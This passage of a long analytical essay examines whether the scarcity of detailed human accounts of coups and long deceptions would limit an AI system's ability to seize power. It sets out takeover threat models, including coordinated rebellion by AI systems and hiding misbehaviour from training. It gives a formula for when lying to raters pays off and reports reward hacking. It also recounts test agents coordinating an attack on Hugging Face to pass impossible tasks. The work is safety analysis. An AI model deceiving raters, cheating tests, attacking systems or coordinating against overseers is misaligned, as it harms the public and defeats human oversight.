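If Christiano is right, more accounts of successful coups might teach AI systems little that they would need for a takeover. Such accounts explain how a small group gained control of soldiers, ministries and radio stations that it didn't already run. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems would already run the equivalents, and would have learned logistics and management by doing their jobs.

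The AI systems would still need to coordinate. The others would crush a system that rebelled alone, so joining makes sense only if enough others will join too. Christiano compares this to an ordinary human revolt or coup. The situation is stable either when every system behaves because it expects the rest to behave, or when they all rebel together. A war could move the world from the first state to the second by making it harder for people to notice and fix problems. A few strange failures could do the same if they persuaded other systems that people were losing control. Timing and reading others' intentions, two of the six skills, therefore remain necessary. Human writing on revolutions would help AI learn these two skills only if AI systems judge one another much as people do.

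Christiano also explains why people might see few failed attempts beforehand. When developers catch an AI misbehaving, they will be tempted to train it not to do that again. It may learn to behave, or to avoid only the misbehaviour that people can detect and correct.

Steinhardt applies the same logic to lying. In his example, human raters give a good honest answer 6 points out of 7, a lie they miss 6.5, and a lie they catch 1. If p is the chance of getting away with the lie, lying scores higher on average only when 6.5p + (1 − p) is more than 6, so p must be above about 91%. A system that followed this rule would go from never lying at a 90% chance of success to always lying at 92%. If AI systems approached takeover in the same way, an absence of clumsy attempts wouldn't show that they lacked the skill.

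The commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay who had worked at OpenAI gave such a similar account that the two accounts shouldn't count as independent support. The commenter added that the danger could arise even if AI were worse than people at long-term planning, provided that it was very good at short tasks and people depended on it to keep other AI in check. This undercuts Barak and Edelman's hope that people could defend themselves with AI built for short-term goals.

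But Christiano's argument applies only once people have handed over a great deal of work to AI systems, and only if those systems share the same fault at the same time. He called his conclusions somewhat speculative and put the chance of such outcomes at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely. In 2023 he also thought people would probably have been fine if every system built with deep learning, the method behind language models, had turned on them at once. Until AI reaches the position he describes, it would need more of the skills of a human plotter, and a shortage of good examples could still hold it back.

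### Using the skills together

Someone who knows how to do each part of a task may still be unable to do the whole. Six skills form 15 pairs, and some conflict. For example, adding allies makes a plot harder to keep secret. If each ally independently has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, a plot with 20 allies stays secret about 36% of the time and one with 50 allies about 8% of the time. A planner who had studied alliances and secrecy separately could know both well and still choose the wrong number of allies.

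Opponents make takeover planning harder because they react. They may close a supply route because it worked the day before. Manuals describe tasks without an opponent, so a model that learned mostly from manuals would be badly prepared.

But people also write about whole contests, such as wars, election campaigns, lawsuits and hostile takeovers of companies. Each of these combines several of the six skills against opponents who respond, and many have left detailed records from both sides. A model could learn from these records how the skills interact as well as how each one works. The reply is stronger when it relies on writing about whole contests than when it relies on writing about each skill separately.

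Whether takeover planning can be put together from writing about other contests still depends on how similar the contests are. In a lawsuit or an election, the loser usually accepts the result because an outside authority will enforce it. In a coup, people are deciding whom to obey while the contest is going on. Wars are closer to coups, but each army normally knows which side it's on. Experiments are needed to show whether skill learned in one kind of contest carries over to another. A model might talk sensibly about all of them and still play badly against a live opponent.

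### Why experienced plotters fail

Coup leaders are often generals or senior politicians who have commanded troops, run ministries and spent decades judging rivals. They therefore have most of the six skills to a degree few readers of history could match, yet many of them fail. Their failures would be hard to explain if seizing power only required combining familiar skills.

One answer is that their opponents are experienced too. When two chess grandmasters play a decisive game, one of them loses, but the loss doesn't show that the player lacks skill or that skill is useless. We should expect frequent failure in contests between equals, so it is weak evidence about how a much more skilful planner would do.

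Plotters also fail because they lack resources or can't coordinate. A colonel may have a sound plan but too few soldiers. Or he may have enough potential supporters but no safe way to identify them, since asking the wrong officer could end the plot. Christiano's two stable situations apply here, because each officer might prefer to join a successful coup but still stay loyal if he expects the others to. Even Cortés and Pizarro, the usual examples of small forces overthrowing empires, depended on large numbers of local allies.

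AI systems might coordinate more easily than people. Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Barak and Edelman, argued that people can exchange information only slowly and don't fully trust one another, while separate AI systems might be able to prove to each other that they are trustworthy. She was describing what future systems could do and did not demonstrate it. Copies of one model might also predict each other easily.

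This explanation of the failures implies that takeover skill matters less, even if a model can assemble it from other writing. The more that resources and coordination decide who wins, the less a good plan helps, whether its author learned from coups or from management textbooks. The danger would then depend more on how much control people give AI systems than on what those systems have read.

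## Whether practice can replace written examples

The second main reply to the scarcity argument is that, although human writing contains few detailed accounts of successful power seizures, AI doesn't need them. On this view, a model gets only its starting abilities from text and gains most of its skill later, by trying things and seeing what works, so a lack of written examples need not limit what it can do.

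### Learning chess without human games

The usual example is AlphaZero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. It learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After four hours of training it played better than Stockfish, a champion program that relied on evaluation rules designed by people. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

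AlphaZero uses a neural network that produces two things for any position: a probability p for each possible move, and a number v that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program searches through many possible continuations, using p and v to decide which ones deserve attention. The search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it takes later moves into account. The program chooses a move from π, and the game continues until the rules give a result z of −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

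(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small term that stops the network's internal numbers from growing too large. The first part pulls the estimate v towards the actual result. The second part is the same kind of penalty that developers use in pretraining, except that the target comes from the program's own search and not from a human writer. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network a better target.

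During training, AlphaZero independently discovered the twelve openings that people play most often. So in chess, a learner could recover much of what people had written down without reading any of it.

In 2025, Silver and Richard Sutton, another leading reinforcement learning researcher, made a general forecast along these lines in an essay on the "Era of Experience". Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarizes it as a shift from learning only from human data to learning from a system's own interactions and observations. Silver and Sutton predict that agents will become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience" (quoted in *DeepMind built an AI that invents*). The word "predominantly" allows for some learning from human text at the start.

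### What a coup doesn't offer a learner

AlphaZero had exact rules, so its search could work out which position would follow from any move. It could play as many games as it needed. Its training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions, and used 5,000 specialized processors solely to generate games. Every game had an indisputable result. Playing itself also gave it an equally strong opponent at every stage, whereas a beginner who only played Stockfish would lose every game and have little idea which moves to change.

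The table compares chess with deceiving a person who rates a model's answers, and with seizing power.

| Condition | Chess | Deceiving a rater | Seizing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | No, but raters react in fairly regular ways | No, and people change their behaviour once they suspect a plot |
| Many attempts | Millions of games | Many thousands of answers | Almost none |
| Clear score | Win, draw or loss | A rating for each answer | Often clear, but only at the end |
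| Opponents of suitable strength | Yes, a copy of itself | Roughly, since some raters are easier to fool | No, the state can use its full strength against a first attempt |

AlphaZero therefore shows that practice can replace human examples under conditions that a power seizure almost entirely lacks. An AI could still practise something else and apply what it learned to a power seizure. This would work only if practice gives language models new abilities, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

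### Does practice add abilities or bring them out?

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning might teach it to do new things, or it might only make the model do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. In the second case, the training corpus still limits what the model can learn, and the argument that practice can replace written examples is much weaker.

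In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly on maths and programming problems with answers a computer can check. They gave each model k attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but has about a 72% chance of at least one success in 128 independent attempts. Pass@k with a large k therefore shows roughly which problems a model can solve at all.

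The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models, known as base models, caught up and then overtook them. On one maths benchmark, a large base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on 25 very hard problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find solutions already within its reach.

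Liu and colleagues, who developed a longer form of reinforcement learning called ProRL in 2025, argued that this pattern holds only in fields the base model already knows well. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the ProRL models on about 3,400 questions, with up to thousands of attempts at each. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Most of the 48 were outside maths, which fits Liu's argument. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts tested.

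For takeover, though, pass@k may understate what training achieves. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the model trained with ProRL succeeded on 96% of single attempts and the base model on 12%. Both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts, so by the pass@k standard the trained model had learned nothing new there. Someone planning a coup doesn't get 2,048 attempts, so it would matter a great deal if training raised a model's chance of producing a given plan from one in eight to nearly certain.

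The change inside the model can also be small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write solutions to competition maths problems, but replaced its preferred word fragment with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. This affected about 4% of the text and recovered about 90% of the improvement from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35%. These results suggest that the base model already had most of the necessary ability. The solutions also became nearly twice as long, which suggests that a few well-placed decisions can redirect a long piece of work.

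All these tests involve problems that a model answers in one go. Seizing power would require it to act, see what happens and act again. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple version of this with questions that took two searches, where the second depended on the result of the first. Each agent had 64 attempts at each of 100 questions. The base agent solved 77, an agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and an agent trained to imitate expert examples on the same practice problems solved 73.

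The trained agent's lead over the base agent could easily be due to chance. It solved five questions that the base agent couldn't and missed one that the base agent solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Its lead over the imitator is more convincing. It solved nine questions that the imitator couldn't and missed one that the imitator solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that agents trained over several rounds of action stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew.

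Zhai's experiment doesn't establish that practice beats examples in general, because its expert examples came from notes attached to the dataset, and better ones might have taught more. Wu and colleagues found the opposite in maths, using the same model and the same problems to compare the two methods. Training on worked solutions maintained or widened the range of problems the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four.

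### Practice needs some success to build on

Some of the disagreement may come from how hard the practice problems were. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew what was in each model's training data. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, let it solve problems it previously couldn't, including some with more than 14. Practice on problems it could already solve only made it more reliable, and practice on problems that were far too hard didn't help much.

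In a second experiment, the researchers placed the same arithmetic in a different kind of story. Later practice failed when simple examples of the new kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When they made up 1%, practice succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the model had read only two-operation examples in that setting. Practice could therefore replace the hard examples, but the model still needed to read some simple ones first.

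This result suggests that a model might not need a full account of a successful coup if it had read enough about small mutinies and palace intrigues. But it also suggests that a model needs to have read something relevant, and accounts of seizing power probably make up far less than 1% of real training text. These models had only 100 million parameters, so the percentages may not apply to much larger ones.

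Hard problems are also difficult to learn from for a simple mathematical reason. A common form of reinforcement learning has the model try the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the average. If attempt i scores rᵢ, its training signal is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

with a tiny number added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, so every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Barak and Edelman's example of a 200-step task, which a system completes about once in 28,000 tries, shows how serious this can be. With eight attempts in each group, only about one group in 3,500 would contain a success.

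Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by giving models a few worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they briefly trained a model on a teacher's solutions to 20 maths problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve, then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

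Written examples therefore still mattered, but a few dozen were enough. This weakens the scarcity argument, because history might well supply a few dozen useful accounts of power seizures. But in these experiments a computer could check each answer immediately, so the model could build on those few examples with a lot of practice.

### How training gives practice in deception

Deception comes much closer to meeting these conditions. Steinhardt's example of lying to a rater is one case of a general rule. If an honest answer scores h, a lie that the rater misses scores u and a lie that the rater catches scores c, lying pays on average when the chance p of getting away with it satisfies

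p > (h − c) / (u − c)

Steinhardt's scores (h = 6, u = 6.5 and c = 1) give his threshold of 10/11, or about 91%.

The threshold depends on how each outcome is scored. If developers scored a caught lie at −10 instead of 1, lying would raise the model's expected score only if the chance of success were above 97%. If the task were so hard that the model's honest answer scored only 3, lying would raise the expected score at any chance above 36%. If an honest failure scored no better than a caught lie, any chance of success would be enough. The incentive to lie is therefore greatest on tasks the model can't do, which are often the hardest for people to check.

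A model doesn't have to calculate any of this. Suppose it occasionally lies in answer to two kinds of question, and raters catch half the lies on the first kind but only 2% on the second. Lies on the first kind average 3.75 points and lies on the second about 6.4, so training discourages the former and encourages the latter. The model learns when it can get away with lying, even though it would be a poor liar overall. The score also arrives soon after each answer, and Kahneman and Klein thought people need that kind of feedback to become expert.

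*Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* tested a related kind of learning in five games, each with a flaw that a model could exploit, such as a score that didn't properly measure success at the task. Nobody trained the models to cheat, but they consistently learned to exploit the flaws, at the expense of correctness or safety. This behavior carried over to new tasks, and other models could learn it from data that a trained model had produced.

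Finding a loophole isn't the same as making a person believe something false, though, so this is only indirect evidence about deceptive skill. The rater example is also limited to single answers. Someone who fakes loyalty for ten years gets no score along the way, and ratings of short conversations would give a model no direct practice at such a long deception.

### Where an AI could practise seizing power

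A developer could build a simulated country and let an AI try to take it over a million times. This would provide the attempts and the score, but the programmers would have to guess the rules, such as when an officer would change sides. The AI might learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation, as the models did with the flawed games, and the resulting plan could fail against a real army.

Language models could play the officers instead and would respond more flexibly. But they would know how officers behave during a coup mainly from human writing. If the accounts are too few or too vague to teach an AI how to plot a coup, they may also fail to teach the models how officers would respond. In that case, the AI could practice many times, but against simulated officers who don't reliably behave like real ones.

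Ordinary work avoids this problem because the people are real. As developers let AI agents run businesses, the agents can learn from how actual customers, suppliers and staff respond. A thousand copies of an agent, each running a shop, would together gather a thousand years of experience in one year. But they would still need three years to see the results of a three-year strategy. They would also be practising among people who mostly obey the law and expect everyone else to do so.

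AIs could also practice by competing with one another. Learning by self-play has a solid basis in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a strategy exists that no opponent can beat on average. No such strategy is guaranteed to exist when three or more players can form alliances. Whether a promise is worth making then depends on whom the other players trust, and AIs that have dealt only with copies of themselves may develop habits that people don't share.

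How well practice can replace written examples depends on the kind of takeover. An AI trying to persuade generals would need to understand them. In Christiano's scenario, where AI systems already do most of the important work, they would mainly need to predict one another, and contests between AIs would be good practice for that. Developers might therefore give AIs useful practice for takeover without intending to.

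### How long a task AI can complete

Any of these routes would be more worrying if AI could already carry out long projects. METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures this with a "50% time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an agent is expected to have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The first four values in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last was added later to METR's regularly updated chart.

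| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Based on the January 2026 figures, it has doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

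A working year is about 2,000 hours, or roughly seven doublings from 16 hours. If the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of that length in under two years at the faster rate and in about four years at the slower one. But a 50% horizon means failing half the time at tasks of that length, which is a poor success rate for a plot that can be tried only once. The horizon also measures how much human work an agent can replace, not how long it can keep a plan going as events change.

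The tasks are also very different from politics. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies a lot between kinds of task. Politics involves people who may become suspicious while a plan is under way, a difficulty that doesn't arise in fixing a bug. The trend is good evidence that AI can keep a long technical job on track, but weak evidence that it could manage a conspiracy among people for a year. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from practice rather than better pretraining.

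### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and together they achieved things that none could have managed alone.

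This is the best evidence so far that AI agents can organize themselves on a large scale without being told to. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Human plotters find this kind of cooperation very hard because each has to worry about who will betray the others.

These agents had an easier problem than seizing power, however. Many of them had the same aim from the start, which was to get a passing score on tasks that OpenAI hadn't realized were impossible. Steinhardt's formula makes their behaviour less surprising, since an agent that is certain to fail if it acts honestly has little to lose by cheating. The agents weren't trying to control a company or a government, and they didn't have to win over people with different interests.

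METR's investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training, so the agents may already have had some practice at working together in this way. METR also had to rely heavily on AI to read the records, and warns that the AI readers were often unreliable.

Although the agents were a large, well-coordinated group, they also made a serious mistake about their own situation. They spent days trying to get around a check that, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put in place, and they could have cheated without attacking anyone. They were good at the technical work, where they could see whether something had worked, but they had no such feedback about what the people running the test were doing. According to the scarcity argument, AI should find it difficult to judge what people are doing in situations like this.

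In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators gave a personal view of the incident, calling it "a major warning shot" and saying it might be the last. A group with better judgment would have stopped once it had a way to cheat, and people might never have noticed.

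## What human writing records about lying and about seizing power

The scarcity argument's factual premise, that human writing holds few detailed accounts of successful power seizures, is only partly true, although both main replies to the argument are compatible with it. Scholars have listed hundreds of successful seizures of states since 1945, but detailed accounts of them are much rarer. The record on lying also has gaps, which the argument omits.

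### Counting coups

Scholars have counted coups more carefully than any other kind of power seizure. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive, and counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The table compares a recent edition of Powell and Thyne's list with the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* and with Colpus, the dataset that Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced in *Varieties of Coups D'état*.

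| List | Period | Successful coups | Failed attempts | Plots that never became attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | Since 1950 | 245 | 246 | Left out |
| Cline Center | 1945 to early 2026 | 472 | 408 | 281 |
| Colpus (Chin and colleagues) | 1946 to 2021 | About half of more than 582 attempts | About half | Not in this total |

Much of the difference comes from definitions. The Cline Center includes coups by rebels and "auto-coups", in which leaders illegally extend their own power. Powell and Thyne leave both out. They also leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression.

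The number of recorded coups depends heavily on what researchers choose to include. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists into one of 1,259 alleged coups, then rejected almost two-thirds of them. They couldn't confirm that 171 had happened. In another 167 cases nobody had openly challenged the leader, and 153 were insurgent fighting rather than coups. The Cline Center later reviewed the rejected cases and added 66 of them to its own list.

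The totals also keep changing. An earlier Cline Center edition, which ran to 2023, had 1,000 events, 161 fewer than the current one. Between the two editions, successful coups rose by 7%, failed attempts by 16% and plots by 37%. Most of the additions came from rechecking other scholars' lists, so the record of failures and plots was less complete than that of successes. The Center for Systemic Peace, which keeps its own list, is confident that it has all the successful coups but less sure about failed attempts and plots.

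Only some successful coups are the kind of power seizure that matters here. In April 2021, rebels killed Chad's president, Idriss Déby, and the army installed his son instead of the legal successor. The Colpus dataset lists this as a successful coup, though the same ruling group stayed in charge. Chin and colleagues therefore distinguish coups that change the regime from those that only reshuffle its leaders.

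Coup plotters also start with an advantage, because by Powell and Thyne's definition they already hold positions inside the state. These lists contain few close parallels to an AI with no such position, and more to the AI systems in Christiano's scenario, which already run most of the economy.

### Revolutions, conquests and the whole world

Coup lists leave out other ways of seizing a state. For example, Powell and Thyne exclude the fall of Idi Amin in 1979 because Tanzania's army drove him out of Uganda. They also exclude popular uprisings, which political scientists list separately. Mark Beissinger's data on revolutionary episodes since 1900 and the NAVCO data on mass campaigns each have hundreds of cases. Some would overlap with the coup lists, and many of the campaigns failed. Adding the successful cases would still leave a total in the hundreds, or perhaps the low thousands if historians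 counted all the dynasties and conquests of earlier centuries.

Human writing records hundreds of successful seizures of power over a state, but none over the whole world. The largest empires covered only part of it, and they usually grew over generations through many separate wars, with no overall plan.

If taking over the world would be like taking over a series of states, an AI could learn from the hundreds of recorded cases of people seizing power in a single state. If it would be a different kind of task, no existing account describes it, and people defending against it would have no precedent either.

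### How detailed the accounts are

A line in a dataset gives a country, a date and an outcome. The fullest general collection of narratives is probably the *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups d'État* (2022), by Chin, Wright and Carter. Chin, in *Publications*, describes it as a companion to Colpus, with a narrative of each coup attempt from 1946 to 2021 and biographical material on all major coup leaders. It has 1,442 pages, or about two and a half per attempt, including the biographies. At 500 words a page, it would contain about 700,000 words, less than a millionth of a trillion-word corpus. A real corpus would contain many other accounts of the same coups, but most would be short news reports.

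Chin and Kirkpatrick (2023), in *African coups in the COVID-19 era*, wrote longer narratives of 11 recent attempts. Their account of the August 2020 coup in Mali names the leading officers and follows events from a mutiny at an army camp to the president's resignation around midnight. Only one of its eight paragraphs covers the day of the coup, and the rest cover the political crisis beforehand, the officers' backgrounds, and the months of negotiation afterwards. It doesn't explain how the officers came to trust one another, whom they approached, or what they would have done if other units had resisted.

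A reader could learn a lot from this about why Mali was vulnerable and how foreign governments reacted, but little about the plotters' decisions. Chin and Kirkpatrick acknowledge that more information will emerge, and call their work a first history rather than the final one.

Some participants in seizures of power have written about them at length. Julius Caesar wrote an account of the civil war that made him master of Rome. Hernán Cortés reported on his conquest of the Aztec Empire in long letters to the Spanish king. Leon Trotsky, who helped direct the Bolshevik seizure of power in 1917, described it in his *History of the Russian Revolution*. All three accounts are detailed and concern large-scale successes, so they meet every condition in step 3 of the scarcity argument, which correctly says that few such accounts exist. Publishers have reprinted these three many times, and other writers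 have discussed them for generations.

*Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968, revised 2016), by the strategist Edward Luttwak, gives general advice on the conditions for a coup, its planning and its execution. Luttwak treats a coup as the use of one part of the state to gain control of the rest. The book offers an observer's principles but doesn't record how people who followed them fared. About half of coup attempts since 1968 have failed, but that is weak evidence about the quality of the advice, because governments can also read the book.

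For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana, and the book supplies some of the detail that most narratives lack. He argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so the outcome depends on what each of them expects the others to do. This resembles Christiano's account of how AI systems might all behave or all rebel together. A model could learn this principle from a single book, but learning to judge what a particular group of officers expects on a particular night would be much harder.

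### Winners' stories

Most accounts by successful plotters are also attempts to justify what they did. Caesar blamed his enemies for the war. Cortés had defied the governor of Cuba and needed the king to see him as a loyal servant. Trotsky was writing in exile after losing power to Stalin, who was erasing him from the history of the revolution. A model trained on such accounts would learn how winners want people to see their victories, which may differ a lot from how they won.

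Sometimes other witnesses correct the record. Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, wrote his own history partly because he objected to a version that gave Cortés too much credit. After most coups, though, the people who know what happened have good reason to stay silent, especially if they promised favours, paid bribes or betrayed friends.

Winners may also credit their planning for what was luck. Suppose half of all plots are well planned, and good plans succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 40%. Then 40 of every 100 winners had bad plans. If all 100 write memoirs praising their foresight, readers can't tell which 40 were lucky, and will think planning matters more than it does.

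Comparing successes with failures helps show which traits are linked to success. If 80% of successful plotters kept their group small and 80% of failed plotters did too, then keeping the group small doesn't predict success. Powell and Thyne's list, with 245 successes and 246 failures, is big enough for such comparisons. A difference of about nine percentage points in how often a trait appears would stand out from chance, if the cases were independent and historians knew whether each plot had the trait.

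It is much harder to learn how the traits work together, because ten yes-or-no traits can combine in 1,024 ways, more than twice the number of attempts on the list. The record can therefore support a few broad rules about coups but can't show which combination would work in a new case. An AI that learned only from coups would face this limit however carefully it read.

### What plotters know but don't write down

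Some know-how never gets written down, even when the people who have it are willing to share it. For a 1995 study of tacit knowledge, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapons designers and found that much of the work depended on judgment, which people acquired by working alongside experienced colleagues. They argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world could partly lose the ability to make such weapons, even if the documents survived.

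Seizing power probably also relies on tacit knowledge. An officer who has served with a colonel for ten years may know from the colonel's tone whether a promise is serious, but couldn't write a rule that would let a stranger judge. The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited, however, because weapons designers work with materials that few people ever handle, while novelists, diplomats and ordinary gossips have written for centuries about reading people's intentions. A model may have learned much of that general skill from their writing, but it would still lack knowledge of the particular people involved.

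If tacit knowledge matters, people who have been close to one coup should be better placed for another. Most plotters never get a second attempt, but some do. In Mali, Assimi Goïta helped lead the August 2020 coup and then removed the interim president in a second one nine months later. According to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem*, the elite unit that helped bring Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009 backed the protesters who forced him out in 2025. Soldiers in such units can learn from one another without writing anything down. But these cases don't show that experience caused the later successes, since the same units also had the weapons and the right location both times.

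### What failed attempts can teach

Failed seizures of power can be more informative than successful ones, but the scarcity argument counts only the successes. After a failure, investigators may confiscate the plotters' papers, and defendants in a trial have reasons to explain who did what. The plot to kill Hitler in July 1944 is one of the best-documented coup attempts. Interrogators questioned many of the conspirators, and some survivors wrote memoirs. These records show that officers hesitated for hours because they weren't sure whether Hitler was dead. If the coup had gone smoothly, accounts of it would show less clearly how much depended on whether officers believed he was dead.

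A failed plot provides evidence only about the steps the plotters reached, so a ten-step plot that collapses at the third step provides none about the last seven. That evidence may also go out of date, because rulers who survive a coup attempt often use it to concentrate power and reorganize the army.

Other failed coups leave almost no written record. In March 2021, soldiers attacked Niger's presidential palace at about three in the morning and fled after half an hour of fighting. Chin and Kirkpatrick found no public trial and no statement from the alleged leader, and his motives remain unclear. More than a year later, the army quietly dismissed him and five other officers.

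Trial records can also be false. Powell and Thyne don't count a coup attempt that a government alleges only afterwards, in a trial. They cite the political scientist Kebschull's warning that a reported plot may be "deliberately contrived nonsense". A model trained on the transcript of a show trial would get an example of deception and learn what a government wanted people to believe about plotters, but it would learn little about coups.

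The word "successful" therefore matters less in step 3 than it first appears to. A model could learn substantially more by also studying well-documented failures, though mostly about how plots begin and break down. Failed plotters can't report on running a country after seizing it, which is part of keeping power.

### The record on lying

Lying is much easier to learn from text than seizing power is, because people often lie in writing. A fraudulent email is itself a lie, so a model that learns to continue one is practising something close to lying, whereas a report of a coup only describes the coup.

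Models may still learn some kinds of deception from human writing better than others. Steinhardt, for example, thought that pretraining text taught flattery much better than outright deception. He pointed to research by Perez and colleagues, who found that language models repeat the apparent views of the person they are talking to and give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. Models did this even before training on human feedback, so pretraining text alone seems to encourage it. Steinhardt suggested this might be because people online tend to talk to others who agree with them.

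Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) take a less restrictive view in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, noting that human data contains manipulative behaviour and that language models trained on internet text seem to learn both persuasion and manipulation from it. This is consistent with Steinhardt's comparison of amounts, because text can contain a lot of manipulation and still contain far more flattery than careful fraud.

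Fiction is the main reason to doubt that outright deception is rare in human writing. In *Othello*, Iago tells the audience what he wants Othello to believe about his wife, Desdemona, then leaves her handkerchief in another man's lodgings. When Othello later sees the man with it, he takes the lie to be confirmed. Murderers in detective stories prepare alibis by predicting what the detective will check. Both schemes depend on working out what someone knows and might check, the kind of reasoning Steinhardt thought was scarce. Court reports of fraud, spies' memoirs and guides to spotting scams add real examples. Steinhardt's claim may be true of the average web page, but it seems too strong for a corpus that includes several centuries of novels and plays.

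But these examples vary in quality. Characters in novels believe lies when the plot requires it. In real life, people label a statement as a lie only after somebody discovers it or confesses, so the labelled lies are a biased sample. Carroll and colleagues use "covertness" to mean how unaware a person is of the way a system is trying to influence them. The more covert the manipulation, the less likely anyone is to write about it. Many successful lies must be in the corpus as ordinary statements that nobody has questioned. A model can imitate their style but may not learn that they were lies or why they worked.

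Detailed accounts of deceptions that last for years are harder to find. One excellent example is John Masterman's *The Double-Cross System*, which he wrote at the end of the Second World War and published in 1972. British intelligence controlled German spies in Britain and used them to send false reports. Because the British were also reading secret German messages, they could often see which reports the Germans believed and adjust the next ones. Few liars get such good feedback, and even fewer publish an account of it. Step 2 of the scarcity argument therefore holds for short lies, but good inside accounts of sustained deception may be nearly as scarce as those of coups.

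### Fiction and imagined AI takeovers

Power seizures are also common in fiction, from *Macbeth* to stories about robots that overthrow their makers. People who worry about AI have published many detailed takeover scenarios, including Cotra's story about Alex. Some describe an AI acting for itself, and others describe a human group using AI to stage a coup. If someone publishes a strategy as an example of what AI could never think of, later training data may include it.

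These texts are plentiful, but nobody has tested the plans in them. Online readers sometimes point out mistakes, and authors revise their scenarios in response, which may remove the most obvious errors. But these readers have never seen an AI takeover either, so if they stop objecting to a plan, we know only that it persuaded them.

Such writing may affect what a model is inclined to do more than what it can do. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that text predicting that AI will turn against people could help make the prediction come true, because models learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. He called this self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models on different amounts of text about AI. Misaligned behaviour became more common with more text about AI behaving badly and less common with more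 text about AI behaving well.

The experiment supports Turner's claim about inclination, but it didn't test whether the models became better at planning a takeover. Stories might still teach some skill, since a writer who knows politics well can portray a conspiracy accurately. But if they mainly affect inclination, removing takeover stories from a corpus could make a model less likely to attempt a takeover without making it less capable of one.

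### How researchers could count the examples

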